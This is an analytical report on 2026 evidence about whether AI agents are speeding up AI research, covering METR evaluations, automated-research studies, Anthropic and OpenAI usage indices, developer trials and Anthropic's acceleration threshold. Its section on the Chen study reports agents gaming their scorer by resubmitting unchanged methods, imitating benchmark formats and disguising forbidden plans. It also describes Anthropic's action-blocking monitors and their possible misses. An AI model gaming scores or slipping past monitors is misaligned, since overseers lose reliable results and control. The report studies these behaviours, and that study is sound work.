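METR has since added harder tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that are far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

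In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more for RSI because designing evaluations is a part of AI research where a program can't check the answer.

METR says in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity can delay a measurement or lead it to skip a model release. Time horizons on test tasks also may not carry over to a company's own projects. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter on those projects.

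### Two studies, one model, different results

Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave agents more freedom than most benchmarks do, and their results seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues, whose study Salvaggio cited for the agents' failure to start over, had two agents write papers, and experts rejected both. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known faults in language models, and the agents reduced all ten. Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so a difference between models can't explain the different results.

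| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper | Reduce a known fault in a small model |
| Number of tasks | 2 | 10 |
| Resources | 6 days, $3,000 for model calls, plus chip time | Up to 48 hours, five agents in parallel, about 30 minutes of training per attempt |
| Feedback during the work | AI-written reviews of drafts | A score for each attempt |
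| Final judge | An author of the original paper | A hidden benchmark and automated audits |
| Standard | A paper worth publishing at a leading conference | Better than the model before training |

Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

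The agents did the engineering well, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. This surprised the people running the study, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own.

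The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work immediately. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents had an AI reviewer that never recommended accepting a draft and found many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

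Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case their own setup had caused the earlier problems. Sol spent its budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

This is weak evidence for a general claim about AI research. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were publicly sceptical that runaway RSI is near. But the reviewers' main complaint was that the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments, which doesn't look like a matter of taste.

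Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, set up something closer to the search programs. Their agents worked on faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each attempt, an agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, writes a short description of a new training method, and trains the model. A separate program then measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closes on each benchmark:

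(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

It combines results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. The mean falls to zero if any one result fails to improve, so an agent can't make up for a failure on one benchmark with a big gain on another. The program also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were partial, however. On sycophancy, the agents closed roughly a quarter of the gap in the runs for which Chen and colleagues give figures.

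Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. On average, the agents outscored the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the check on general abilities, so any agent score above zero beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

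The different standards explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues count a familiar method as a success if it makes a model less sycophantic, but a conference reviewer would ask what is new about it. The agents built 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy on the same published approach.

Scores probably explain more of the difference, because an agent that can't tell which of its ideas is promising can try them all if each takes half an hour to test and gets a score. The agents that had scores did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human researcher's idea, which suggests that the quality of the first idea matters little in this kind of search. The agents in the other study received only written reviews, which listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, so they had to work out which problems were fatal.

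An earlier Anthropic project fits this explanation. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. They could score each method by how much it closed the gap between the weaker model's performance and the strong model's full performance. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

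Chen and colleagues' system also makes it much easier to abandon a bad idea, because it starts a fresh session for every attempt, with notes on what has already failed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could have handed the problem to a fresh copy of themselves, but they rarely did. Their two questions are worth running again with forced restarts, which would help separate poor judgement from a problem that better software could fix.

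Agents that are scored can also cheat to raise the score. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating it failed to recognise. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents tended to give up impressive claims when the evidence went against them.

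Honest mistakes may be the bigger worry in research without a reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The experts noticed the errors in the two rejected papers, but each expert had spent months on the same question.

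Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, which was the closest either study came to RSI. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full safety training. However, the agent had been optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten known faults.

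Faults that nobody has written a test for would need a different approach. Chen and colleagues also expect that some harder faults will appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, 150 attempts run one after another would take more than a year.

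## What do AI companies report about agents in their own research?

AI companies can study agents doing real research, because they have records of what their staff asked for, how long the agents ran and what became of the results. Outside testers have to invent tasks that resemble research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing summaries of their records. These summaries are more relevant than benchmark scores in that they cover real projects, but each company decides what to count, and outsiders can rarely check the counts.

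### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a measure it describes as a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the top three levels. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

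By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked at AL5.

In its June essay, Anthropic describes how its employees' work changes with experience. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent at AL4 is roughly in the position of the second employee. "Leads" is an odd word for this level, because the leader of a project usually decides what the project is. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose.

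The jump from under 1% to 26% partly reflects where the scale sets the boundaries between levels. Suppose an agent needed an instruction at every stage of an experiment in February, but only one at the start and one in the middle by August. If that moves the experiment from AL3 to AL4, the index counts the whole experiment as newly led by AI, though the agent may be doing only a little more of it than before. Progress within a level doesn't affect the 26%. More than 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, so another modest improvement in the agents could produce another large jump, even if research didn't speed up nearly as much.

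Anthropic built the index from internal work records, such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models assigned the ratings. People could hardly have read that many records, but a model may overrate the contribution of another copy of itself, or miss a correction that someone made in conversation and never wrote down. A constant bias would distort the 26% more than the rise since February. The rise would be less trustworthy if the rating model changed between the two dates, or if staff started writing more about their agents.

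The share also depends on how much each task counts. If a quarter of the tasks on Epoch AI's list involve writing code but engineers spend half their time on them, an agent that leads all the coding and nothing else would have automated 25% of the tasks but 50% of the engineers' working time. To compare itself with Anthropic, a company would have to use the same task weights as well as the same scale. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic hopes other companies will reproduce the index and third parties will validate the results.

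Anthropic also disclosed how many agents it runs. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. People can't check every step of that much work, so software does most of the monitoring. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes a monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed actions it should have blocked.

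### Anthropic's code and working hours

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote, which was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that has been added to the shared codebase, so it leaves out experiments that nobody kept. The figure also counts a line as Claude's even if a person specified exactly what the line should do.

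In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote only that Claude produced a "large majority" of merged code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast. These statements are compatible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people still have to review the code and that this review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

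A report on Anthropic's workforce followed in October. Its authors include two economists at the company, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and an employee of the software company Atlassian. They used internal data and 17 interviews with employees. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, they found that each engineer was making about five times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as six months earlier. They added that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code.

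A fivefold rise is hard to explain if engineers are doing the same kind of work as before, only faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why in a LessWrong post. If every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, and each used to take half of an engineer's time, then even instant coding would only double the number of projects finished and the amount of code written. Under the same assumption of fixed work per project, a fivefold rise is possible only if coding used to take at least 80% of the engineer's time. The likelier explanation is that engineers now use more code per project. They write extra tests, build tools they would once have done without, or try out ideas that would have taken too much work to check. The extra code has some value, but probably less than the code they would have written anyway, so the gain in research could be far smaller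 than the gain in code. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and the conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree with them.

The October report also compares the hours worked by agents and people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents that employees direct worked six hours for every human hour. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something.

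If the six hours include that waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. If they don't, each employee had about 30 sessions open at once on average, which seems a lot, even though one engineer told the researchers of "an army of Claudes" asking for attention. Either way, people are now the scarce resource. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

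According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when staff had Claude Mythos 5, the estimate was about half that.

METR saw these polls during its review of the company and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. The question is also hard to answer, because someone who had an agent build a tool they would never have built by hand may count all the weeks it would have taken them as time saved.

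METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### OpenAI's research intern

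In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had one. The company uses "automated research intern" to mean AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

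The definition sets no minimum success rate, so it would cover both a system that succeeds at nine in ten of these tasks and one that succeeds at one in four. The announcement is therefore less informative than the usage data that OpenAI published with it.

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and someone at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calls everyone in this group a researcher, including managers and the people who build research infrastructure.

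OpenAI then compared the agents' total running time with the staff's total working time. Until June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight-hour day a person worked, a ratio of 3.1. One agent per person running day and night would give a ratio of 3.0.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. Even as a measure of work it has an awkward property, because it counts time and not results. If OpenAI released a model that did the same tasks in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.6, although the agents would have improved. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's six to one, which covers only interactive agents and isn't limited to a research department.

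Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company started tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew over the same period, but the company's compute also grew a great deal, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

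Agents could influence the direction of research more than that last result suggests, because tokens measure how much text an agent produces, and planning doesn't take much text. An agent might need a million tokens to build a data pipeline and two hundred to recommend dropping the project. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence on this point than the token count.

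The most convincing evidence in OpenAI's post is a drop in researchers' requests for technical help from other teams. Researchers now start fewer posts in the internal channel for these requests, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments saw attendance drop during 2026, and one stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't depend on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, and researchers with a broken experiment have every reason to go wherever they get the best help. It covers only troubleshooting, although troubleshooting used to take up a good deal of researchers' time.

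OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed. It used an AI classifier to estimate from records of researchers' sessions how long each task would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

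These results have several limitations. OpenAI left out every session whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and tasks with a clear outcome are probably the ones that suit agents best. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they learn which tasks agents fail at and stop delegating them, the success rate rises with no change in the agents. It can also fall while agents improve, because researchers may start delegating harder tasks. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or help without which the agent would have failed. The finding also covers only tasks of up to one working day, while the definition of a research intern includes tasks that take several days.

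OpenAI's November update partly addresses this by reporting how often agents succeed on their own at particular kinds of task. These rates vary widely, which gives a much better idea of what the "intern" can do than the label does.

OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its September figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that at about the same time the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster AI progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

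### Google's share of code

Google's best-known figure is also a share of code. In October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure predates the wide use of coding agents, so it is a poor guide to what Google's agents do now. It also covers all of Google's software, of which AI research is only a small part. By October 2026, several frontier developers were reporting that AI produced most of their new code, according to Sarma and colleagues.

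The AlphaEvolve results are more useful for judging Google's research because they measure what agents achieved, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, instead of how much of the work they did. That cut could easily be worth more to Google than a very large amount of routine code, even though 1% is a much smaller figure than Anthropic's 26% or 80%.

### The same work, counted four ways

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A team finishes five tasks in a month, three led by agents and two by people. The last column gives the team's estimate of how much each task contributed to its model's improvement.

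| Task | Led by | Lines of code | Hours a person would need without AI | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up the data pipeline | Agent | 4,000 | 10 | 5% |
| Build a tool for plotting results | Agent | 3,000 | 6 | 0% |
| Write automatic tests | Agent | 2,000 | 8 | 5% |
| Change the training method | Person | 900 | 26 | 30% |
| Choose the experiment and interpret it | Person | 100 | 30 | 60% |

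Agents wrote 9,000 of the 10,000 lines of code, or 90%. They led three of the five tasks, or 60%. Those three tasks would have taken a person 24 of the 80 hours, or 30%. The agents' share of the value is 10%.

All four percentages are correct, and a company could publish any of them. OpenAI's measure, the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays, would add a fifth number. If the agents ran for 120 hours while the people worked for 40, the ratio would be three. It would double if the agents took twice as long to do the same tasks.

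The agents' share can also rise when they do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If nobody would have built the plotting tool by hand, it adds 3,000 lines and one task to the agents' total without replacing any human work. Without the tool, the agents' share falls to about 86% of the lines, 50% of the tasks and 24% of the hours, while their share of the value stays the same.

Value matters most for RSI but is the hardest unit to measure. The team gave the data pipeline 5% of the credit, but the experiment couldn't have run without it, so someone else might reasonably give it half. Lines of code and hours are popular partly because counting them doesn't require this kind of judgment.

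### What the companies leave out

Anthropic's index estimates the share of research that AI automates, which makes it a first step towards the reporting that Sarma and colleagues found missing, but it is one company's prototype. OpenAI used the same Epoch AI list of tasks but applied it to its tokens, so even the two companies that publish the most have not produced comparable figures.

Anthropic has disclosed a little about how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. Raj reports that in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part. The company didn't give the AI-driven share of total compute, but if it measured both figures in the same way, that share was at most about half. If it were larger, safety work in the AI-driven part alone would have used more than the 6% of total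 compute that all safety work used. A single week may not be typical.

Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of time but little compute. METR was also going to check how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but according to the website Globaia, Anthropic dropped that part of the review before METR reached any conclusions.

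None of the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google measures how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas, which is their most important gap for judging recursive self-improvement. The share of code written by AI, the running time and the token count could all be the same whether an agent came up with an idea itself or wrote all the code for a person's idea.

Giving an outside evaluator access has helped only partly. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

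Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold a training method but a much weaker one to withhold a total, such as the share of compute that goes to AI-directed experiments, which would do very little to help a competitor copy the results. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

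## Have agents made AI research faster?

Automating more work does not necessarily make research faster, because a project also involves waiting for chips, checking results and deciding what to do next, and agents can slow some of these steps. No company can rerun its past year without agents for comparison, so the evidence comes from trials with programmers, organisations that adopted agents, and the rate at which new models improve.

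### Where the time goes

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, and writing and fixing code takes 30 of them. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes three days and the whole project takes 73, so Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.37. This assumes that the other 70 days stay the same, which is optimistic because agents that write experiments quickly also submit more of them, and every team in the company uses the same chips. Waiting times grow faster than demand. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submitting a job to getting its result is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. If agents submit 10% more jobs and a cluster goes from 80% busy to 88%, that time rises by two-thirds.

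Someone also has to review the extra code. The last column of this table assumes that time spent waiting for compute rises by a third and review time doubles.

| Stage | Days without AI | Coding 10 times faster | Longer queues and more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting for compute | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Reviewing code and results | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Choosing, designing and interpreting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
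| Total | 100 | 73 | 93 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.37 | 1.08 |

While they wait, people start another project. Only 70 of the original 100 days need a person's attention, and faster coding cuts those to 43, so the same staff could run about 1.6 times as many projects if there were enough chips. But if the chips were already busy around the clock, the company can only run better experiments, not more of the same size, however fast its agents write them.

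### Trials with programmers

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers given an assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks. Access was assigned at random, so other differences between the developers are unlikely to explain the result. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

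*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for experts. In this METR trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

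The 19% figure is out of date because it describes the tools of spring 2025. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is more relevant today, and it is a good reason to discount staff estimates like the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

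Some developers wouldn't join the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose AI makes no difference to half of a developer's tasks and cuts the rest from 20 hours to two. If she submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no effect from AI. One participant described almost exactly this, avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

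The timing also became unreliable, because developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout.

Alternatives to a trial also have problems. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time coding agents had saved them, and got factors from 1.5 to 13. It treats these as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people give agents the tasks that suit agents. METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved them. The median answers were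 between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR is sceptical even of those.

### What happens to the extra code

Studies of whole organisations avoid the problem of developers who won't work without AI, but their comparisons are less clean. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows 802 developers at a company whose management had asked them to double their output. Merge requests (proposed changes to the shared code, also called pull requests) rose to 2.09 times their earlier number. This probably wasn't mainly because developers split their work into smaller changes to meet the target, since the AI-written changes were larger than the others, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41.

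Human review did not keep up. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company merged the same proportion of changes as before and undid no more of them later. He et al. put little weight on the merge rate, because a more lenient review lets more changes through. The steady number of reversals is better evidence that quality held up, though it would not reflect faults that nobody had found yet.

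The company completed about twice as many changes, even though the AI-written ones took 22% longer from start to finish.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code reached users. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But as MIT Sloan summarised in September, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

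They explain this with weak links: people still do some steps, and those steps hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two are like left and right shoes, and a high value means that either will do. In a common economic formula, with *C* for code, *H* for human effort and equal weights,

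output = (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity.

An elasticity of 0.25 makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *C* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so a company gains little from still more code once people are the constraint. The equal weights are a guess, but the 24% rise is close to the 30% rise in releases.

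### From software to AI research

Software development is an imperfect stand-in for AI research. A script that tests one idea is useful once it produces a result, even if nobody ever releases it, so the drop between commits and releases may understate how much agents help research. On the other hand, AI researchers may have to wait for a thousand chips to run an experiment, which app developers rarely do, so software data may also overstate how much agents speed up research.

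Review seems to weaken in much the same way, at least in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Among contributors who seemed to run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but their rate was already low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before such agents existed. Skipping review saves a team time overall only if the errors it lets through don't take up more time later.

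Kwa, whose fixed-work argument explains why a jump in code is hard to interpret, has also tried to turn code into a research speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that other work can partly substitute for it. If *M* is the increase in code and *β* the share of time that went to coding, a researcher's output rises by

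*M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This answer barely changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2, but it does depend on the new code being as good as the old. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and people ask it for things they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Allowing for all this, he settles on about 2.5.

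Kwa's model is hard to reconcile with the GitHub data. He considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible at Anthropic, because the company's eightfold increase in code would then require coding to have become absurdly fast. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25. At that value, Kwa's equations imply that coding is about 270 times faster and takes up 1.5% of a researcher's time. The two elasticities aren't quite comparable, since Kwa's describes one researcher's work and theirs describes a chain of production. Still, padding would explain the conflict well. If much of the extra code has little value, the useful increase is less than eightfold and doesn't require an absurd speedup.

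Faster researchers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because it needs compute too. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

With compute held constant, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are hardly more than informed guesses, but the formula explains how a company's staff can feel that agents have transformed their work even though the company's research is not yet twice as fast.

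### The pace of released models

If agents were making AI research much faster, better models should eventually arrive more quickly. Testing this requires a common scale for models that took different tests years apart, and the Epoch Capabilities Index provides one. Epoch AI estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α* for each benchmark, so that the predicted score is

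1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

On Epoch AI's scale, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When a benchmark becomes too easy for newer models, harder ones replace it, and results from models tested on both place the benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Since 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The pace did increase once, in April 2024, after which Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster than before. That was well before agents did much research, so a faster pace doesn't have to come from AI helping with research.

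The writer Ramez Naam concluded in September 2026 that AI had become more capable but was not improving any faster. The public index supports this conclusion. If the rate of progress had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year when GPT-5 came out, the best public score in September would have been about 182.

Agents could still have contributed to progress that follows a straight line. If each point is harder to gain than the last, research has to keep speeding up to hold the rate steady, and agents may have provided some of that extra speed. The units are also arbitrary. A gain of fifteen points a year coincided with time horizons that doubled every few months, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another.

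Revenue is a poor measure of research, though its growth looks more like acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly constant three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. The growth rate of the total rises as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's own growth rate changes.

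### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for accelerating AI research, so the company has to keep judging its own pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes three conditions for meeting the threshold. The company must observe or expect two years of progress in one year, relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and its fastest sustained pace without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

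Over 2026, Anthropic's answer went from no to a qualified yes. It reports its judgement in the system card released with each model, which covers capabilities and risks. In April, the card for Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic's pace "well short of" such a doubling. Progress had jumped, as the title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes, but Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. The Claude Opus 5.5 card in September still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times.

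The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an update to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, because the card is about one model, while Anthropic based its statement in the prospectus on future models and the company's overall rate of progress. But Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders can't check its forecast.

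There is a decent argument for judging by forecast. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going while a model was in development, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had noticed one significant acceleration only after it happened.

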